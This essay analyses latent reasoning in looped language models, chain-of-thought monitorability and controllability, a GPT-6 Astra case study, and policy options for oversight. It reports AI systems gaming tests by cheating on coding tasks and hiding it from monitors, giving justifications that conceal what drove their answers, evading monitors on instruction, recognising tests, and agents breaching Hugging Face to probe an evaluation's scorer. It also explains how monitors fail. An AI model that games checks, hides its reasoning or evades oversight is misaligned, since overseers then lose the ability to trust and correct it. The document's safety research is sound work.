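These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Lu and colleagues looked for separate steps in a fixed order, while the later study looked for changes in which answer the model favours. A model could improve its answer gradually, and sometimes change it, without computing any intermediate result that people would recognise. Calling this process "search" or "backtracking" goes beyond the evidence, because the later study changed the answer options, not the hidden states. The negative finding is also limited, because Huginn solved only 19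 percent of the full set of sums and may never have learned a stepwise method for them.

### Whether training keeps each loop close to words

*Emergent Search and Backtracking* defends its readings by arguing that a state from the middle of a long run should be readable through Huginn's closing layers. Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, so those layers had to turn the state after every loop count into a prediction. This also helps explain why the coda lens works after the last looped layer and fails after the first, whose output never goes straight to the closing layers.

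The argument is weakest for readings from the earliest loops, where Lu and colleagues saw most of the change, because fewer than one in fifty training draws gave a loop count of eight or fewer. It also doesn't show that the readings capture everything in the state, because training requires only that the closing layers can predict the next word from it. The state may contain plans or intermediate results that affect later loops without affecting that prediction.

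Ouro is a cleaner test because its training scores a prediction after each of its four loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found that at the ends of the first three loops, the logit lens matched the model's final choice of word up to 92 percent of the time. One layer before the end of the last loop, agreement was 71 percent. The states are most readable at the ends of loops, where training scores a prediction, and the layers in between can use another format.

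### The Jacobian lens on looped models

Wang and Reid applied the tool from Anthropic's study of verbalizable representations, which had examined ordinary models. For a hidden state *h* at one layer and a later state *h*′, the Jacobian lens computes

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h* over many texts

scores for each word = unembed(*J h*)

*J* estimates how a small change in the earlier state affects the later one, and the model's output layer converts the result into words. For looped models, Wang and Reid counted each run of a layer as a separate layer, which gave 192 layers for Ouro and 68 for Huginn at 16 loops.

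Wang and Reid first used Ouro's final state as *h*′, and the first three loops decoded to punctuation, which looked like a negative result. When they used the state at the end of each loop instead, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onwards. To trace the problem, they used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which never mentions Italy. With the lens, they could follow "Italy" from the middle of a loop to its end but not into the next loop, although both loops represented the concept. Wang and Reid explain that each loop converts its conclusions into a form close to words, and the next loop converts them back into its own format.

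If an experimenter removes a concept from one loop of Ouro, the next loop tends to rebuild it, so the edit has to continue through all the remaining loops. In Huginn, edits work only within about two loops of the state that the lens targets. A single edit at the wrong point, or one that is too small, would wrongly suggest that a concept had no effect. In one test, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

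With these precautions, Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn and Ouro both hold concepts that people can name and that affect the models' answers, much as Anthropic found in ordinary models. Huginn could name concepts it had computed itself 98 percent of the time when the researchers redirected those concepts. In 97 attempts, it never named a concept inserted from outside, although Ouro could. A model's failure to report a concept therefore doesn't prove that the concept is missing from its hidden state.

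Aswal and colleagues report that researchers have begun to extend the lens to continuous thoughts. They also cite a case where its readings suggested a strategy, but interventions on the same directions did not confirm it.

Natural language autoencoders, another tool from 2026 for ordinary models, are meant to give a fuller description of a hidden state than a list of words. One model describes the state in plain text, a second tries to rebuild the state from that text, and training rewards an accurate reconstruction. A fluent description may still be wrong, because the first model could guess the state's contents from the subject of the prompt, or the two models could come to use words in ways that help reconstruction but mislead a reader. None of the studies of Coconut, CODI, Huginn or Ouro described here used a natural language autoencoder. If one were applied to a latent reasoner, its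 descriptions would need to be tested with the same controls and interventions as the output of any other decoder.

### Misleading questions

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered models' inputs rather than their hidden states. The changes left the correct answer the same but pushed models towards a wrong one. The eight latent-reasoning models tested, which covered text and images, were generally less robust than models that write out their steps. The difference was largest when the attacker could see inside the model.

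The altered questions changed the thoughts substantially in the text models but hardly at all in the image models. Replacing the image models' thoughts with zeros also barely affected accuracy, so the errors must have arisen elsewhere. The comparison doesn't isolate latent reasoning as the cause. For text, Chen and colleagues compared specialised latent models with general-purpose models without the same training, and narrow training on maths problems might itself make a model easier to mislead.

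### A protocol for a new model

These results suggest an order of work for anyone testing a latent reasoner:

1. **Remove the latent steps.** Compare the model with one that has practised answering without them, and check that neither writes its reasoning out instead. If accuracy holds, the task doesn't need latent steps, and decoding them won't explain how the model solves it. A harder task is then the next thing to try.
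2. **Train a control without the feedback.** Give it the same data and stages, with pause tokens in place of thoughts. Any pattern that appears in both models comes from something other than the feedback.
3. **Decode at the points that training scored.** For Huginn and Ouro, these are the ends of loops. If the known steps appear much more often than steps from unrelated problems, the experimenter has a hypothesis about the method. Nonsense is inconclusive until other decoders have failed too.
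4. **Swap states between two problems and keep the question fixed.** In a looped model, keep the edit in place through the later loops. A switch to the other problem's answer is strong evidence that the state carries the relevant step. If noise of the same size causes as many errors, the edit has probably just damaged the model. If nothing changes, the content was unnecessary here, though a second route may have taken over.
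5. **Repeat the tests on wrong answers and on tasks where the model has something to hide.** Success would support using the decoder as a monitor. Failure would mean that it works mainly when the model is solving a problem in the expected way, which is when a monitor is least needed.

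## Judging the effect on chain-of-thought monitoring: the case of GPT-6 Astra

Swapping hidden states between problems requires a model's weights, which OpenAI does not publish for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Outsiders have to judge Astra mainly by how much a monitor can learn from its written reasoning and how far the model can shape that reasoning. OpenAI had published a test for each before releasing Astra.

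### Scoring what a monitor can infer

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In each, a monitor answers a question about what another model did during a task. In intervention evaluations, researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must say whether the change influenced the model's answer. Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, and the monitor must say which steps the model took. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor must identify a property of the result that researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

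The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines the score, g-mean², as the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 200 coding tasks. If the monitor flags 80 of the cheats and wrongly flags 10 of the honest solutions, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every cheat but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.25.

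A better monitor raises the score even if the monitored model stays the same. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol for its tests of Astra, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

In 2025, monitors that were given the chain of thought did far better than those given only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability.

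Intervention scores need careful reading because a hint can shape a model's reasoning without appearing in it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. The scores can also reflect random variation, since a model may change its answer between runs with no hint at all. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released a filtering method that makes the scores less sensitive to questions where this noise dominates.

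### Scoring control over the written reasoning

CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its written reasoning while still solving the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measures it with more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

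No current frontier model complied with instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4 percent of the time. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1 percent, the highest score given in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The models followed such instructions much more often in their final answers, with scores of 38 to 69 percent according to The Decoder. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

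OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning will probably also struggle to keep a plan out of it. But the test is a proxy, since it measures whether the model obeys a harmless user request, and a model with something to hide would have to control different features of its text.

Controllability was higher in larger models and fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one open model, OLMo-3-7B, during reinforcement learning on mathematics. But developers can raise controllability by fine-tuning. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fine-tuned open models to follow instructions in their reasoning, the models also became better at following the instructions in OpenAI's test, with no change to their architecture.

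### What is known about Astra's layers

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra repeats some of its layers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI published Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, on 3 September. Its sections on training and monitorability don't mention repeated layers or a loop count, and refer only to "any architectural changes".

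The claim that Astra repeats layers therefore comes from the press, while the limit on depth comes from OpenAI. Any particular loop count is a guess, and it can't be worked out from Pachocki's comparison. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could take up to 200 layer steps per token. It could reach 200 by running 100 layers twice, by running 50 layers four times, or by using 200 separate layers with no loop.

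The comparison counts against the most alarming interpretation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* introduced the news as the arrival of "neuralese recurrence", the AI 2027 scenario's term for AI systems whose dangerous thoughts escape detection, and then asked whether Astra's version was the same. The scenario's version works like continuous thoughts, and a model that took 1,000 of them in a row would be hundreds of times as deep as GPT-4. This argument assumes that Pachocki meant the whole path between readable tokens. If he meant a single forward pass, his statement leaves open whether hidden states also travel from one token to the next.

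### What the system card measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. It includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

| Measure | Tested by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obey the instruction | OpenAI | 60.9% | 16.1% |
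| Reasoning samples that obey the instruction | UK AISI | 93% | 48% |
| Time horizon on maths without written reasoning | UK AISI | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

OpenAI compares chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control. In the same length range, the older GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7 percent of the time. AISI warns that its estimate of Astra's time horizon may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training.

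Monitorability also fell. OpenAI plots it against reasoning length, and Astra scores below Sol at most lengths, whether the monitor sees only the chain of thought or everything. Astra scores higher when the monitor sees only actions and answers. In two environments, the higher score reflected a real gain in openness, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

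OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more often empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Among longer chains of equal length, the gap mostly disappears in three environments but remains in two others, which involve destructive actions and a patient's opinion about a health question. In those two, the added information changes Astra's answers, but Astra justifies them with reasons that seem independent of that information.

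Comparing chains of similar length helps explain the decline, but a monitor in ordinary use still has to work with the short chains that Astra writes. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than Sol's and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear, though people can generally follow it.

In tests where researchers told the models to avoid detection, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, but neither model could hide long calculations that it needed to write out.

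OpenAI released Astra partly because its other tests suggested that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour in these tasks by judging the chain of thought, which had become less informative, so some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This problem affects OpenAI's other tests less, because in several of them the misbehaviour shows in the model's actions.

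### OpenAI's study of November 2026

On 10 November OpenAI published a broader study of what makes written reasoning harder to monitor, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). Pachocki was one of the study's senior researchers. According to Inc. Russia, it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It examines how four factors affect two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

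Pretraining affects the first proxy. Base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, also reason better without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that log-perplexity on the company's main test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as expected given the text bottleneck.

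*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised controllability in Astra-class models, whereas it had lowered controllability in OLMo-3-7B. The two training runs differed in many respects. OLMo's was limited to mathematics, where nothing rewards a model for following instructions about style. A broader mix of tasks might teach a model to follow instructions in its reasoning too. Whatever the explanation, OpenAI's result from March no longer supports the hope that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

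The fourth influence is text written by other models. When Wang, Low and colleagues fine-tuned student models on reasoning from a more controllable teacher, the students became more controllable too. A developer that trains each new model partly on its predecessor's output could pass the trait on without intending to.

Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though they call both proxies imperfect. No-CoT capability measures what a model could do without writing out its reasoning, which doesn't establish what it does in practice. For Astra, the system card provides that evidence by showing that the model does write less reasoning.

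The link between controllability and monitorability is less certain. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls the relationship an open question. It cites a finding that controllability predicted whether models would obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring, but only for some instructions. Control over how sentences begin was predictive, while control over letter case was not. This finding suggests that one of the card's most striking examples, a physics solution Astra wrote entirely in alternating capitals, is weak evidence about the risk.

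By contrast, *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less* reports that training models to adopt seemingly harmless personas made their reasoning less monitorable, even though the training didn't involve concealment. Controllability therefore seems worth tracking as a warning sign, but a rise in it from 16 to 61 percent doesn't correspond to any specific loss of monitoring.

### Newer figures from GPT-6.2 Astra

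GPT-6.2 Astra, a later release, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the summary of its system card relayed by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The later model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

In a simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor and missed 19 percent of the violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51 percent. Exame, which reports these figures, notes that the card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the higher miss rate.

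This is the reverse of OpenAI's 2025 result, when access to the chain of thought helped in almost every setting. The monitor may have failed to flag some actions because the chain of thought gave a plausible justification for them. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. It could not easily check this with another company's model, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The published figures cover only missed violations, so g-mean² can't be calculated from them, and the monitor given the chain of thought may have raised fewer false alarms.

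### Did looping cause the decline?

OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it is "quite confident" that the changes in controllability are "not differentially due to any architectural changes". It is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of some earlier models, though not GPT-5.5's. It found no clear loss of monitorability from that grading.

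OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only controllability. Most of the measured decline in monitorability comes from shorter reasoning and, in OpenAI's words, a "reduced propensity and necessity" for putting it into text. This suggests that Astra can do more without a chain of thought, an ability that some architectural changes improve, according to OpenAI's November study. OpenAI's statements therefore don't rule out that looping made Astra harder to monitor.

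Architecture might also affect controllability indirectly. OpenAI found that controllability rose along with no-CoT capability, and a model that can answer without its chain of thought can fill it with anything. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug in its chain of thought, then answered correctly. OpenAI could test for this indirect effect by giving models with and without the architectural change the same reinforcement learning. The word "differentially" suggests such a comparison, but the card's discussion of controllability doesn't describe one.

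Architecture could have a larger role if Astra is two or three times as deep as its predecessors, which Redwood Research suggests is possible. As a rough check, Astra's time horizon is 8.6 times as long as Sol's, or 3.1 doublings. *Think Fast* estimated from open models that each doubling corresponds to 1.3 times as many layers. At that ratio, Astra would need 1.3^3.1, or about 2.3, times Sol's depth.

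This falls within Redwood's range, so greater depth could explain the whole jump. The agreement is weak evidence that it did, because the ratio is as uncertain as Redwood's guess about the earlier models.

A better base model could also explain the jump. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published figures as showing little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then renewed gains from GPT-5.3 and a large improvement by GPT-6.2. Astra came out partway through that improvement, so it would probably have been better at reasoning without writing out its steps even if OpenAI had not changed its layers.

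OpenAI's 2025 study had already found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model also needed more computation to run, which the researchers call the monitorability tax. They trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. But the larger models were both deeper and wider, and the researchers trained each size only once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from depth.

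Some commentators think the trend matters more than its cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that chain-of-thought monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now, and that OpenAI has no promising backup. The cause still matters because a developer can choose not to repeat layers but can hardly choose not to train better models. In their 2025 position paper on monitorability, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote that paper.

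Reinforcement learning is currently the best-supported cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning, since OpenAI saw controllability rise during that training. If Astra uses looping, that probably contributed to its shorter reasoning, but no published evidence shows whether looping contributed more than better pretraining did.

### Separating architecture from general capability

The cleanest experiment would be to train two models on the same data, one with repeated layers and one without, and compare them at the same log-perplexity. Suppose the ordinary model has a no-CoT horizon of 4 minutes at a log-perplexity of 0.80 and 8 minutes at 0.76, while the model with repeated layers reaches 20 minutes at 0.76. The difference between 8 and 20 minutes would then be due to architecture, since the two models predict text equally well at that point.

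However, looping can also lower perplexity, and this comparison would leave out any effect that has. If the ordinary model only reached 0.80 with the same training compute, the total effect of choosing the looped design would be the rise from 4 to 20 minutes. A developer deciding whether to use loops needs this larger figure, while the smaller figure shows whether loops make a model harder to monitor than its general ability would suggest.

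Log-perplexity suits this kind of comparison within one company but is less reliable between companies, because scores depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz also relays researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement.

Both models should then go through the same reinforcement learning, without reasoning traces from any other model, since training on traces from a model with controllable reasoning could make theirs more controllable too. If controllability rises equally in both, the architecture is not responsible. Monitorability should be compared at equal accuracy as well as equal length. If a looped model solves the same problems with half the text, a monitor has less to read, and matching only by length would hide that.

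If Astra loops and was trained with varying loop counts, OpenAI could more quickly run the test suggested earlier, which compares one finished model at several counts. OpenAI would need to measure both the no-CoT horizon and the length of the written reasoning. If using fewer loops shortened the horizon and lengthened the reasoning, that would show that the extra loops replace some of the written reasoning.

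## Deciding what developers should limit or disclose

Only OpenAI can run such tests on Astra, so outsiders depend on what it decides to publish. A regulator could accept that, require companies to disclose how deep their models are, cap the depth, or ban unread recurrence, in which a model feeds hidden states back to itself without turning them into text. Developers could adopt any of these policies voluntarily.

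### Leaving the choice to developers

One argument against any rule is that written reasoning was never a reliable record. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can mislead. A model may justify an answer it has already reached, write text that accompanies a computation without describing it, or hide information in its choice of words. Ordinary training can make this worse. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewarding safe-looking outputs can make the reasoning look safe too, even when training never grades the reasoning.

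Latent reasoning might ease that pressure, according to a forum post called *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* An ordinary model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answer, so training on the answer also changes the reasoning. Continuous thoughts look so different from output text that they might change less during this training. The post's author thinks the main claim is about 80 percent likely to be false. The post also suggests using different weights for thinking and output, which a developer could try while keeping the reasoning in text. *Output Supervision* describes two changes to training that also keep the reasoning in text and that improved the trade-off between monitorability and performance.

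Latent reasoning isn't always harder to monitor than written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares the two on maths and question answering, and finds that the difference depends on the task and the monitor. DiffusionGemma's speed also shows that the efficiency gains are real.

Companies also have their own reasons to keep reasoning in text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that readable reasoning helps companies debug models and detect misuse, and that recurrent models are slower to train. Astral Codex Ten adds that each extra loop uses computation that could produce more written tokens, so a company with limited computation has reason to stop after a few loops.

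The case for restraint is that written reasoning, though flawed, has helped people understand what went wrong in AI incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR examined the agents' reasoning and actions, and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. That motive would probably have been harder to establish from the actions alone. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity had it been running. Davies and Bearman also cite a later incident report in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to follow.

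Competition could also lead companies to abandon text reasoning despite the reasons for keeping it. One commenter on *13 Arguments* expects every AI company to adopt neuralese if it brings meaningfully better capabilities, once they have dealt with its immediate drawbacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's Pachocki has said he wants to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Even if a company limits the loop count when it releases an open looped model, anyone who runs the model can raise it.

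The 25 experts interviewed for a government study disagree about whether such a race is likely. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. According to the institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, hidden-state reasoning would severely weaken current monitoring if it arrived. Taylor and colleagues are also concerned about models that store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions.

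Taylor and colleagues don't think tools for reading hidden states can substitute for readable text yet. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods are not mature enough for broad safety-critical use. They therefore recommend keeping reasoning and memory in text "where possible", saving enough logs to reconstruct incidents, and tracking what models can do in a single forward pass. The phrase "where possible" leaves open how much capability a developer should give up for readable text.

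### What Redwood wants companies to disclose

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would let companies choose their own architectures but make them report the consequences. It has three parts:

| What the company reports | Who checks it | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| The depth of its models, and ideally whether agents share hidden states | Outside evaluators, who can rely on interviews with staff | The detailed architecture |
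| Its evidence on monitorability, including stress tests | Outside experts, who see the full results and run their own experiments | Intellectual property, which the public versions can leave out |
| Its policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning | Readers, using information the company supplies | No specific exemption |

The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They would include research prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it. Ideally, the public would learn the depth of the deepest model in real use and of the models that staff use most widely. The company would also publish its method for measuring depth and apply it to open models. If it found a shortcut that lowered the figure for its own models, it would have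 to use the same shortcut when measuring the open ones.

Evaluators could check the figures without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to tell them if the company's account was false. This protects trade secrets, but evaluators have to know what to ask. If they asked only about the number of layers and loops, for example, they would miss the extra depth that a shared cache can add. Davies and Bearman would instead give qualified outsiders, such as government bodies and accredited researchers, the architectural details they need to check the claims themselves. That would be a stronger check, but with a higher risk of leaks.

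A company could also report how a new design changes what its models can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research suggests measuring this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Suppose earlier models gained one point without written reasoning for every point they gained overall. A design that adds four points without written reasoning and one overall would deserve attention, even if its depth looked ordinary.

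The stress tests would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without being noticed. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid the monitor, then improve the prompt, then fine-tune the model to evade monitoring, because a model might deliberately perform badly when only prompted. In other tests, which would use real misbehaviour, researchers would look for the largest step of reasoning that the model left out of its text and check whether a weaker, trusted model could still spot the problem. Outside experts might repeat their review every six months, and perhaps whenever a new method made a near-frontier model much deeper.

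Redwood Research wants companies to state in a policy which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would change their minds, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. It also wants them to disclose roughly how much of their research goes into such architectures, so that outsiders can debate the policy before a finished model appears.

Disclosure alone doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. OpenAI reported Astra's loss of monitorability, drew considerable criticism and released it anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. They still think shared reporting could help companies coordinate, since each would know whether its competitors were also making sacrifices to keep their models readable. They propose five indicators, including legibility and how much the chain of thought helps a monitor. At least one company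 has reported each indicator, but the figures are currently hard to compare because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all leave some out and use different methods.

According to Constantin, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must already send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, mitigations and external evaluators' findings, and includes five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Those samples could show how little a model wrote before it acted, but not what it computed between input and output. Constantin doesn't say whether the code requires depth or loop counts. A report due at market launch would also arrive later than Redwood's, which would cover prototypes.

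### A ceiling on depth

A ceiling on layer steps would go further than disclosure but still treat loops and ordinary layers alike. Astral Codex Ten argues that a looped model gives a harmful plan no more room to develop before the next written token than an ordinary model of the same depth. On this view, a regulator that objects to 1,000 layer steps should object whether they come from loops or from 1,000 separate layers.

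This is a good argument for not restricting modest looping, and it also shows what a ceiling should limit. Developers could still choose the most efficient design below that ceiling.

The number is hard to choose. A ceiling of 17,000 steps, which no open text-reasoning model in Redwood's survey exceeded, would let the 60-layer model from the earlier worked example run its whole stack three times. *13 Arguments* sets the threshold for defining neuralese at 10,000 "heavy" operations, such as matrix multiplications, and counts about five per layer. The same 60-layer model uses 300 of these per pass, so it could loop 33 times. Nobody proposed that threshold as a safety limit, but the elevenfold difference shows how little people agree on what counts as deep.

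Experiments don't yet justify a particular number either. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of whether looped architectures reduce monitorability. It varies the loop count using Ouro, the only open model family its researchers found that allowed this and also reasoned well.

A fixed ceiling would become stricter over time, since ordinary models have been getting deeper without loops. If a regulator raised the ceiling each year, it would mainly restrain sudden jumps. A ceiling also couldn't prevent a better-trained model from doing more within the same number of steps, which may be part of what happened with Astra. It would have to apply to the highest loop count an operator uses, and it would be nearly impossible to enforce on people who download the weights.

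### A ban on unread recurrence

Some researchers want to ban recurrent architectures because open-ended hidden computation could let a model reason without writing anything down. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher said that a move to architectures that reason in latent space is probably the most worrying threat to monitoring. A ban would not require anyone to agree on a number, as a ceiling on hidden computation would. It would also be easiest to adopt now, while no frontier company has confirmed that it uses continuous thoughts, because going back would be much harder once companies had built products on them.

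However, a ban on all recurrence would be poorly targeted. It would prohibit the compressed memories in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, which Redwood considers a moderate concern, but still permit an ordinary transformer with 1,000 layers. A more sensible ban would cover feeding the top hidden state from one token into the first layer at the next, and passing hidden memories between sessions or agents without readable text, because these designs can extend an unread chain of steps almost without limit.

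Even this narrow ban could put the developers it covers at a disadvantage. It would rule out designs such as the full-bandwidth transformer, which learned more from the same amount of text, while developers outside the regulator's reach could keep using them. A ban would also have to exempt small research models, or nobody could learn to interpret the latent states before a competitor deployed a model that relies on them. The case for a ban is therefore stronger if the leading companies all agree to it, with Redwood's disclosures to check compliance, than if it binds only one of them.

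### Training models to reveal more

Developers can also try to make the written reasoning more informative and leave the architecture as it is. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought helps to predict its output. For each prompt *x*, they sample *n* chains of thought *z* with their outputs *o*. The reward for chain *i* is

(1/length of *o*ᵢ) × [log *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σ *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

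where the sum covers all *n* chains. Suppose there are four chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is zero.

The method caps the rewards for the most informative quarter of the chains, so that training concentrates on the rest. It also penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given chain, to discourage the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't directly trained to satisfy a particular one.

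In one test, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that cheated on 86.3 percent of programming tasks and hid it from a monitor. Training reduced cheating to 26.6 percent. The monitor caught 37.4 percent of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4 percent, and wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of the other solutions. Detection improved greatly, but the monitor still missed most of the cheats. Its g-mean² score, the share of cheats caught multiplied by the share of other solutions correctly cleared, would be about 0.36, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Much of the benefit came from the model cheating less rather than admitting more.

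They also tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B after training it to shorten its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56 percent of the monitorability lost in that training and kept 80 percent of the token savings. On AIME maths, it recovered only 24 percent. The original loss on the science questions was small, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. Another language model supplied the scores.

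None of these experiments used a latent reasoner, and the reward formula suggests why the method may work poorly when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. If a model can compute the answer 49 without writing any steps and always gives that answer, the answer has a probability near 1 after every chain. The reward is then close to zero whatever the chains contain, so training has nothing to reinforce. When the output varies, as with a choice of actions, the reward can be larger, but the model can earn it by stating its action in the chain without explaining how it chose it.

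Anwar and colleagues partly checked for this by counting the chains in which at least one passage changed the probability of the final answer. When they started from the normal GPT-OSS-120B, the share on science questions rose from 41.9 to at most 45.5 percent, well within the margin of error. The method can therefore make reasoning more informative without clearly making the answer depend on it. More informative reasoning may be enough to detect a harmful action, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee that long reasoning must pass through text.

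*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three other training methods and finds that each can raise measured monitorability, though by varying amounts. One method rewards the model based on a monitor's judgements, which risks teaching the model to please that monitor.

If a model doesn't need the text it writes, a remedy has to reduce how much it can do without that text. Karthik, Liza and colleagues, in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, propose teaching a model to end its forward passes early when a token is easy to predict, which should leave less room for hidden computation. An operator could already do something similar with a looped model trained at several loop counts, by running fewer loops for high-risk work. The model would then probably have to write more or be less accurate. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes confining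 dangerous capabilities to separate parts of the network, where a monitor could detect their use, but nobody has yet run the experiments it suggests.

### Where the three companies stand

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI acknowledges that the company can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read hidden states. He also wants continued development to be subject to widely mandated safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He doesn't propose a limit on depth.

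Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with external evaluators if it is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, Davies and Bearman report. Anthropic also warns of a high risk of accidental leaks. Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators raw chains of thought "to bound latent capabilities" when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Its researchers devised the measure called opaque serial depth, but that doesn't commit the company to publishing the results for its own models.

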